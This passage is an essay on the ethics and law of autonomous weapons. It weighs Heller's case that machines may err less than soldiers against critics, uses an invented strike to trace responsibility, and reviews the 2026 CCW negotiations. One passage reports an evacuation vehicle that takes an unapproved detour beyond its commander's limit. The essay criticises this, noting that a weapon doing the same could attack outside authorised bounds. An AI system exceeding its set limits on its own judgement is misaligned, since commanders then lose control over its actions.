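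A machine could have made the same mistakes. A weapon programmed to look for those arches or that model of car would have found the same targets. Software might have prevented the hospital strike by showing how many other buildings had arches, but it would not have needed control of the weapon to do that. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the two strikes with this year's strike on an Iranian school. As her title indicates, she holds the institution responsible, and an institution can change its procedures even if its soldiers' psychology stays the same.

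### Moving the decision earlier

Heller would still give people a role, but he would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from M. L. Cummings. Before a battle, people would choose a lawful type of target and make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They would have time to reason deliberately, whereas soldiers under fire rely on quick intuition.

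This answers the objection that biased people would be programming the machines. It also narrows Heller's conclusion, because his argument depends more on a lack of time than it first seems to. If people reason well when they have time, their failings under fire are a poor reason to delegate decisions that can wait, such as whether to bomb a factory. Fear and exhaustion can distort even a slow decision, but a headquarters can usually find someone who is rested to make it.

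Heller lists groupthink among the biases that affect soldiers and notes that it is strongest in close-knit groups with firm leaders and little time. A team of programmers working to a deadline could also fit that description, so they may be prone to groupthink too.

### Machines and the people who use them

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic study the ethics of war and belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they deny that critics idealise soldiers. Their first objection is that machines change the people who work with them. For example, a person using a targeting system built on the Pentagon's Project Maven may have to authorise as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, so approving a killing becomes a routine task.

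Heller could use the same example, including the figure of 80 targets, because he regards control over fast weapons as an illusion. Both sides agree that someone who just keeps clicking "accept" is a weak safeguard, but Schwarz and Renic take this as a warning about the machines, while Heller takes it as a reason to stop relying on the person.

Renic and Schwarz had already written about this danger in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing. They cite it in their reply to Heller when arguing that these weapons repeat, and often intensify, moral problems from earlier wars. They warn that people behave worse when they surrender their agency to systematic and anonymous forms of violence.

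Heller thinks machines' lack of emotion is an advantage because they don't kill out of panic or revenge. Engineers might also program them never to attack anyone they identify as a civilian, whatever a commander orders. One proposal would require special permission from two people to change such rules. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but Heller thinks they more often obey. He cites a list of 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year die in deliberate killings.

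His argument is convincing for an army that wants to obey the law. But a government planning a massacre could order different software, or find two officers willing to give permission. If it used soldiers, it would need hundreds to obey, and some might refuse, desert or tell a journalist. Autonomous weapons could therefore reduce killings in anger but make organised killings easier, and which effect matters more depends on who has the weapons.

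Schwarz and Renic also argue that the law of war assumes human agents, with human capacities and failings. Heller answers that its main rules have a "machine logic" of simple categories, such as fighting or surrendering, which is why soldiers can follow them. His argument is the stronger one for rules about uniforms and white flags, because a law written for people can still have rules that a machine can follow, just as a driverless car can stop at a red light. But the law of war also has open-ended standards, such as proportionality, much as traffic law requires drivers to take due care. Heller's answer works less well for these standards, as his own concessions suggest.

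### The evidence about real machines

Schwarz and Renic's strongest criticism concerns Heller's evidence about machines. He cited a Chinese company's system that classified photographs with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a detector that recognised some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. They point out that both figures come from company material. The first system sorted pictures of consumer goods. A promotional video advertised the second for finding concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls, and neither test involved soldiers hiding in rubble.

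In his answer, Heller accepts that corporate claims should be treated with considerable scepticism, but maintains that machines will improve more than soldiers. Image recognition has improved greatly since his first article, which supports his forecast. To meet his own standard, however, a state would have to test a particular weapon in conditions like those in which the weapon would be used.

Even a perfect test would leave part of the disagreement unresolved. Schwarz and Renic think it matters in itself that a machine has no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. Heller objects that this would rule out autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. He quotes the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who have their own moral objection to these weapons but accept that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override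 it. Rejecting even that trade is a value judgement that no experiment can refute, but anyone who accepts it still needs to know whether the weapons would save those lives.

### Marta Bo's doubts about the comparison

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, questions whether anyone can cleanly compare humans with autonomous weapons. Armies mostly plan to use people and machines together. Programmers choose the data, software proposes a target and an officer approves it, so a programmer's mistake can cause a software error, which can then lead the officer to make a mistake. Bo therefore thinks the useful question is how people and machines perform together.

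She also asks what the machine's error rate should be compared with, since armies have few statistics on how often people misidentify targets. Governments disagree about how many errors are tolerable, and test results may be a poor guide to how the software would perform in new circumstances.

Heller replies that psychologists have studied soldiers' decisions in realistic simulations, and that armies know how often soldiers hit what they aim at. One army study he cites tested 2,000 soldiers in simulated combat, and a quarter couldn't reach the lowest passing score of 23 hits out of 40. These figures measure parts of the task, but not how often soldiers attack the wrong people in a given kind of fight, which is the baseline Bo asks for.

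Without that baseline, critics can't show that people are better, either. Much then depends on who has the burden of proof, and Heller puts it on the state. If Bo is right that the figures don't exist, Heller's own standard would for now forbid many of the weapons he hopes for.

His reply about testing is better. Soldiers also meet situations they never trained for, and no exercise can give them a realistic fear of death. A machine doesn't need to experience fear in training because fear won't affect it in battle. But machines running the same software can share an error in a way that soldiers don't. If an enemy finds a pattern of paint that makes a truck look like a tank, every copy of the software may make the same mistake until someone corrects it.

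On human-machine teams, Heller argues that people should be in the loop only if the machine is untrustworthy. This is too simple, because a less accurate person can still improve a more accurate machine. Suppose that out of 100 targets, an officer working alone would misidentify ten and the machine would misidentify five. The officer reviews the machine's list, catches three of its mistakes and wrongly blocks four good targets. The team then attacks two wrong targets instead of five, but it also misses the four good ones. An army would have to test whether its own reviewers improve on the machine.

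Bo also rejects the idea that war must always leave some mistakes for which nobody is accountable. Heller's answer doesn't take up that objection.

### From human error to machine decisions

An experiment to support Heller's conclusion would have to give soldiers and a machine the same scenes, information and time. It should include exhausted soldiers, because soldiers in war are often exhausted, but also smoke, damaged cameras and an enemy who tries to fool the software. Researchers would have to count missed targets as well as wrongful attacks, because a machine that never fired would kill no civilians.

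They should also test a third group of soldiers who receive warnings from software but make the decision themselves. If this group does best, human error is a reason to buy the warning system rather than the autonomous weapon. Software could also restrain people, for example by blocking a strike on a listed hospital until a second officer confirms it. It wouldn't need to be good enough to choose targets, because its mistakes would delay attacks instead of starting them. A delay can still get soldiers killed when they are under fire, so this suits planned strikes better than an ambush.

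One of Heller's best points is that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait longer to see whether a stranger is reaching for a gun. A remotely controlled robot has much of the same advantage, because its operator is not in danger. Autonomy improves on remote control here mainly when the radio link fails or the operator has too many robots to watch.

Herwin Meerveld and colleagues go further in the title of *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), which Bo cites among works that expect machines to be more accurate than people. Heller makes a similar argument from law. Because the law requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians, he argues that a state that could reduce civilian casualties by using an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers would have to use it. Even Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur who opposed machines killing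 people, accepted that such an obligation could exist.

That is hard to object to if the weapon really does better than every practical alternative. But the duty is to spare civilians, so it would equally support using a warning system or attacking more slowly. Even if refusing to use AI would be irresponsible, an army could still have good reason not to let it choose whom to kill.

Fewer civilian deaths in each war also might not mean fewer deaths overall. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that a government may go to war more readily if it can fight without losing many soldiers or killing many civilians. If deaths per war fell by 20 per cent but wars became 50 per cent more common, total deaths would rise by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). He replies that most modern weapons have made war easier in the same way. That is a fair reason not to single out autonomous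 weapons, but it doesn't show that they would save lives overall.

### A mistake in the mountains

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, former Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) describes the kind of error that Heller has in mind. In August 2009, his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan for twenty hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

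Exhaustion and danger may have affected Ramos's judgement, as Heller's research would predict. But the reports he had were all consistent, and a machine working from them might well have fired too. To hold fire, it would have needed something Ramos lacked, such as a reliable map of where the other Rangers were, which would have helped him just as much.

Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions, not make them. He writes that a system that combined sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, which is close to Heller's view of where they will succeed first. But Ramos thinks they can never replace human judgement in close combat on the ground, where a child at the roadside could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

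His experience supports the case for a warning system better than it supports "never", because a person's judgement failed that day and one battle can't establish what future machines will be unable to do. It also illustrates the issue of responsibility, which error rates don't measure. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. If an autonomous weapon had fired instead, even one with a better record than a tired platoon's, it is much less clear who should have taken responsibility.

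## Who answers when nobody had time to decide

Ray Ramos could take responsibility for shooting at his own side because he had authorised the fire himself. It is harder to say who should answer in the following invented case.

At two in the afternoon, a captain defending a supply base switches on an autonomous weapon for one hour. It is allowed to attack trucks carrying rocket launchers within four square kilometres around a road. Before each attack it displays the target for four seconds, during which a sergeant can press a button to stop the attack. At 2.41 the software mistakes a truck loaded with pipes for a launcher. The sergeant is paying attention but needs about ten seconds to make sense of a new target. The weapon fires and kills five civilians.

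Other people had made decisions long before that. A colonel had approved the weapon for the base and accepted the four-second setting. The manufacturer had found in tests that the software mistakes one in 200 civilian trucks for a launcher, and reported this to the defence ministry. The ministry bought the weapon anyway and never told its captains about the error rate.

| | What they knew | What they controlled | What they might face |
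|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | An image, for four seconds | A stop button | Discipline if inattentive, otherwise probably nothing |
| Captain | The road and its traffic, but not the error rate | When, where and for how long the weapon ran | Discipline, or a charge of negligent killing under national law |
| Colonel | The four-second setting | Whether the base used the weapon, and how | Discipline, or a criminal charge if prosecutors can prove what the colonel knew |
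| Manufacturer | The error rate, but not the road | The software and the warnings that came with it | A claim for damages, if a court allows one |
| State | The error rate and its own plans for the weapon | Purchase, training and rules of use | A duty to compensate, if the attack broke the law |

### How human limits can reduce responsibility

The sergeant's defence is that four seconds wasn't enough time to assess a target. People don't usually blame someone for failing to do the impossible, and criminal law mostly doesn't punish it. A lifeguard who can't reach a swimmer in time, for example, has committed no crime.

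But the sergeant could have pressed the button in four seconds. If the orders had been to stop every attack they didn't understand, the sergeant could have obeyed, and the five civilians would be alive. But the weapon would then hardly ever have fired, so an army that wants to use such a weapon will tell its supervisors to stop only obvious mistakes. The sergeant's excuse depends on that order, so whoever gave the order can't use the same excuse.

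The army might instead blame the sergeant. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system, even if they had little control over it. An Army board came close to doing this when it faulted a Patriot director for not aborting a missile in flight.

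A civilian case shows how an operator can end up taking the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road, but federal investigators also criticised the car's software and Uber's supervision of its drivers. The sergeant did nothing comparable, so blaming the sergeant would be much less fair.

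Human limits can also weaken the legal duty to take feasible precautions. Protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. Given a minute to decide, the sergeant could zoom in, compare the truck with an earlier image and radio a patrol, but none of this is practicable in four seconds. If lawyers consider only what the sergeant could do, the law requires fewer precautions when the weapon is faster.

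That result depends on which decision counts as the attack. If the captain launched the attack at two o'clock, the captain had to take precautions for the whole hour and had time to count the traffic, close the road or choose a quieter hour. If each shot is a separate attack, nobody decided on the one at 2.41. The first interpretation fits the law's reference to people who plan attacks, and it removes the incentive for speed. But a government could still argue that it needed the fast setting for military reasons, which the definition of "feasible" allows it to consider.

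### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that nobody would answer for such deaths in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. In outline, he argues:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. A truly autonomous weapon makes choices that its makers and users neither control nor fully predict.
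3. The programmers are therefore not to blame for those choices, especially if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets.
4. The commander is not to blame either, because the commander's orders do not determine what the weapon attacks.
5. The machine can't take the blame, because it can't suffer and so nobody can really punish it.
6. Nobody can therefore fairly take the blame, and using the weapon is wrong.

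Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to be hard to control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

The first premise is too strong if it covers every death. A careful artillery crew may kill someone hiding in a building that every source reported empty, and it seems wrong to insist that somebody is to blame. A weaker premise is that an army shouldn't organise its operations in a way that leaves nobody answerable for deaths it could predict. That is enough to raise a problem for the army in the invented case.

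The second premise fits Sparrow's aircraft much better than the weapon on the road, which had no motives of its own. People gave that weapon a target profile, and it made a kind of mistake that its manufacturer had already measured. The manufacturer knew the error rate and the captain knew the road, but neither the manufacturer nor anyone at the base knew both. The ministry could have fixed that by sending the captain the error rate.

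Nobody could do the same for an error that no test had revealed. The gap is therefore more serious for systems whose behaviour depends on complex training, or which encounter conditions their testers never considered. Even then, people can answer for using a weapon they knew they didn't understand.

### Going back to an earlier choice

A person who causes their own inability, or sees it coming, can't rely on it as a full excuse. In 1956 New York's highest court let prosecutors proceed against Emil Decina, whose car had killed four children while he was having a seizure. He couldn't have steered then, but he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive alone.

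Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier decision. In the invented case, the colonel accepted a four-second window, although timing a few sergeants would have shown that it was too short. The sergeant's inability was therefore foreseeable, so under tracing the colonel is still responsible even though the sergeant is excused.

How much the captain should have foreseen depends on the traffic. If 200 civilian trucks use the road in an hour and the software misidentifies one in 200, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (199/200)^200, or about 63 per cent. With five trucks it is about 2.5 per cent. A captain who knew the error rate and switched on the weapon beside the busy road would be reckless. But the ministry did not share the error rate, so the captain can fairly be held responsible only for failing to ask for it.

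Tracing works less well when many people each take a small risk. Suppose the army uses the weapon 300 times, each time on a quiet road where the chance of a mistaken attack is one per cent. No captain does anything very reckless, yet the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 95 per cent. The ministry can predict that civilians will die, but not where or under which captain. The same is true of artillery in a long war, and courts don't treat a general as a criminal merely for knowing that some shells will go astray. Ministers can still answer for such a policy in parliament, and the state can pay compensation for the harm it causes.

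The earlier decision may also have been reasonable at the time. If the manufacturer changed the software a month after the colonel approved it, the colonel had, in an important sense, approved a different product. Tracing responsibility then leads to whoever accepted the update, and possibly to nobody if the update was automatic.

### Proving what someone knew

Even when responsibility clearly traces to the captain or the colonel, a war crimes prosecutor must prove their state of mind. Under the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime if someone intentionally directs the attack against them, but the captain intended to attack launchers. The treaty generally requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have mostly read this to mean that recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough for a conviction.

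Other courts have been stricter. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. Under that standard, prosecutors could charge the colonel if they found, for example, a signed report warning that sergeants needed ten seconds. Without such a document, the colonel could plausibly say that the setting had seemed long enough.

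Prosecutors also struggle with these questions when people choose every target. After the strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said the label "war crimes" is usually reserved for intentional acts. Autonomy adds to this problem because in the invented case nobody chose the truck, even by mistake.

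A lesser charge may be more realistic. Many armies can punish dereliction of duty, and many countries criminalise negligent killing. But prosecutors would usually work for the state that fielded the weapon, and a trial could expose the ministry's decision to withhold the error rate.

Good records would make every kind of charge easier to prove or disprove. A weapon can log what it displayed, for how long and under which settings, and an army can record who read each test report. A record that the sergeant had four seconds would protect them from unfair blame, but the log wouldn't show what the captain understood when pressing the switch.

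### Weapons that nobody can recall

Another reply to Sparrow is that commanders already answer for weapons they can't call back. An artillery shell may fly for most of a minute, and nobody thinks its crew stops being responsible when the shell leaves the gun. The captain gave up control for an hour instead of a minute, which might seem only a difference of degree.

What the person chose matters more than the length of time. The artillery crew chose a location and knew roughly how far from it the shell might land, while the captain chose an area and a kind of target and left the software to select a truck that fitted. A landmine is a closer comparison than the shell, since the soldier who lays it can't recall it and doesn't choose its victim.

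The comparison with mines only partly supports the reply. Soldiers can answer for where they lay mines, but governments decided that this wasn't enough, and most of them joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Countries that kept mines accepted rules about recording minefields and making some mines deactivate themselves.

Under the International Criminal Court's statute, commanders are also criminally responsible for crimes their forces commit if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, so the doctrine seems well suited to the colonel's case.

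Command responsibility doesn't fit, however, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The sergeant committed none, and the weapon can't commit one, since it isn't a person and has no intentions. Prosecutors would have to try the colonel for approving the weapon, and would again face the problem of proving intent. A legislature could solve this by making it an offence to field a weapon while ignoring a serious known risk to civilians, whether or not a subordinate committed a crime.

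### The manufacturer and the state

The manufacturer is an obvious target for a lawsuit because it built the software that made the mistake, but the US Supreme Court gave military contractors considerable protection in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor can avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers it alone knew of. The manufacturer in the invented case reported the software's error rate, so it could probably use this defence if the ministry had approved the design.

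That result is defensible, because the manufacturer couldn't know whether the army would use the weapon on a busy road or an empty one, and its warning about the error rate gave the ministry what it needed to decide. If the manufacturer had hidden the error rate, it would deserve much more of the blame. Criminal charges would be unlikely in either case, because helping with a war crime is usually punishable only if somebody committed one.

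Under international law, the state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders and even if no individual is guilty. The families wouldn't have to show whether the captain, the colonel or the ministry was most at fault. Countries that belong to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it, so somebody in the ministry should have had to consider the error rate.

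State responsibility still requires a breach of the law. If a court decides that the army took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake, the deaths may be a lawful accident for which the state owes nothing. A court that takes a generous view of what was feasible in four seconds therefore protects the state as well as the sergeant.

The families may also have nowhere to bring a claim. National courts usually can't hear cases about a foreign state's military operations, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. The families may have to rely on a voluntary payment, like the one the United States made to relatives of the passengers on Iran Air 655 without admitting liability. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes a more dependable system in which states would pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons,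 even if nobody intended them. Families could then be compensated without a long search for a guilty person, but a rich state might treat the payments as a minor running cost.

### Orders given in advance

Several Australian researchers propose basing responsibility on the order a commander gives before the machine acts. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace "meaningful human control" with mission command, which armies already use for people. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A lieutenant who loses radio contact can then act without waiting for orders.

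Their example is a casualty evacuation. A commander tells an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to a field hospital, compares three routes and picks one. The commander orders it to stay concealed and to report any change that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle requests approval, but its message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision partway through.

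Like Heller's certification before battle, meaningful human command moves the important decision to a time when people can think. It also works when jamming makes continuous control impossible, and it makes tracing easier because the commander's order shows which risks they accepted. In the invented case, the captain might have written, "Attack launchers only when they are stationary and no civilian truck has passed for five minutes." If the weapon could follow that order, the captain would have made a real decision about the danger to civilians.

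The evacuation also shows a difficulty with the idea. The vehicle exceeded its commander's limit, and Hepworth and colleagues treat this as good initiative because it served the commander's purpose. If a weapon lost its link and attacked a truck just outside the permitted area, the attack might also serve the purpose of protecting the base, but the captain could fairly say that they had never authorised it.

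Commanders can trust lieutenants with broad orders partly because a lieutenant who goes too far can face a court martial. Mission command normally divides responsibility between the person who gives an order and the person who interprets it. Software that replaces the second person can't be court-martialed, so nobody holds that share of the responsibility. Armies can give the commander all of the responsibility, but then the commander should be able to set limits that the machine never crosses.

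Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people make a series of decisions before deploying any system. People do make those decisions, but as the case of the captain and the missing error rate illustrates, none of them may have known enough to be fairly held responsible for the result. Hepworth and colleagues also want accountability to rest partly on the military unit as a whole. That may suit a review of training and procedures, but nobody can court-martial a unit, and each member can blame the others.

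### What the Geneva talks offer

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The 2023 REAIM Call to Action includes a similar promise in its sixth paragraph. Under this principle the army can't blame the weapon for the five deaths, but the principle doesn't help anyone decide which of the sergeant, the captain and the colonel is responsible.

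Since 2024 a group of government experts has worked on possible elements of an agreement. The version dated 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes several measures that bear on the invented case:

- **Time and area.** States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. One hour and four square kilometres could comply, since the draft contains no numbers.
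- **Stopping the weapon.** States should make sure that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can deactivate or destroy itself. A timer that switches the weapon off at three o'clock might be enough, even if the sergeant can stop nothing.
- **The operator.** States should provide training and understandable displays, and take steps against automation bias. There is no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one person may supervise.
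- **Responsibility.** States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, and states must ensure individual accountability and investigate possible violations.

The draft therefore covers what the captain should decide in advance much better than what the sergeant can do during the attack. The four-second window would break none of the draft's specific rules, but critics could still object under its general requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", or its ban on using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The second objection would be strong on the busy road, where the chance of a mistaken attack was 63 per cent.

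Delegations disagree about when people must exercise control. In a 2025 consultation described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether people could exercise control before a system selects its target. If they can, the captain's decision at two o'clock might be enough. Otherwise, somebody would have to exercise control at 2.41, and four seconds would be too short for that. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

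The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers systems "capable" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by an operator, so it would probably include a weapon that has a stop button but can attack without an operator. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition may also cover loose networks in which different sensors and programs contribute to each attack. Perhaps nobody will know in advance which components will be involved. An investigator looking into a strike by such a network would have many more people to question than the five parties in the invented case.

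The report's wording on control also changed, from "human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" in the version the delegates settled on. Three days before the report's adoption, Bonnie Docherty had urged them, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to attach "human" to both words. The draft she discussed still contained limits on time, space and the number of engagements.

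Those limits may have been weakened. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the report still specified how people should exercise control and included measures on accountability. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the words about control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. On that reading, the captain's advance decision could be enough.

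### The decision of November 2026

In October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument on AI weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want.

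The members met in Geneva and reached a compromise on 21 November. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The governments postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting.

The main positions remain far apart:

- **The United States** prefers voluntary norms. In March its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 also speaks of judgment rather than control.
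- **Russia** considers existing law sufficient. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form it takes.
- **China** supports developing rules under the Convention and wanted a mandate that all members could accept.
- **The United Kingdom** wants to keep the talks within the Convention and preserve the consensus reached in September.
- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** led the push for a binding protocol.

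Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general, but only 76 that had said by September they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

The claim that existing law is sufficient is partly right about the invented case. The state already has to answer for an unlawful attack, and its own courts can try the captain. But existing law sets no minimum time for the sergeant, and command responsibility doesn't cover the colonel. A binding protocol could require states to fix both problems. A voluntary framework could recommend the same measures, but the families of the five civilians couldn't base a legal claim on it alone. The experts have until the end of 2028 to draft the text, and the United States or Russia could block a binding version.
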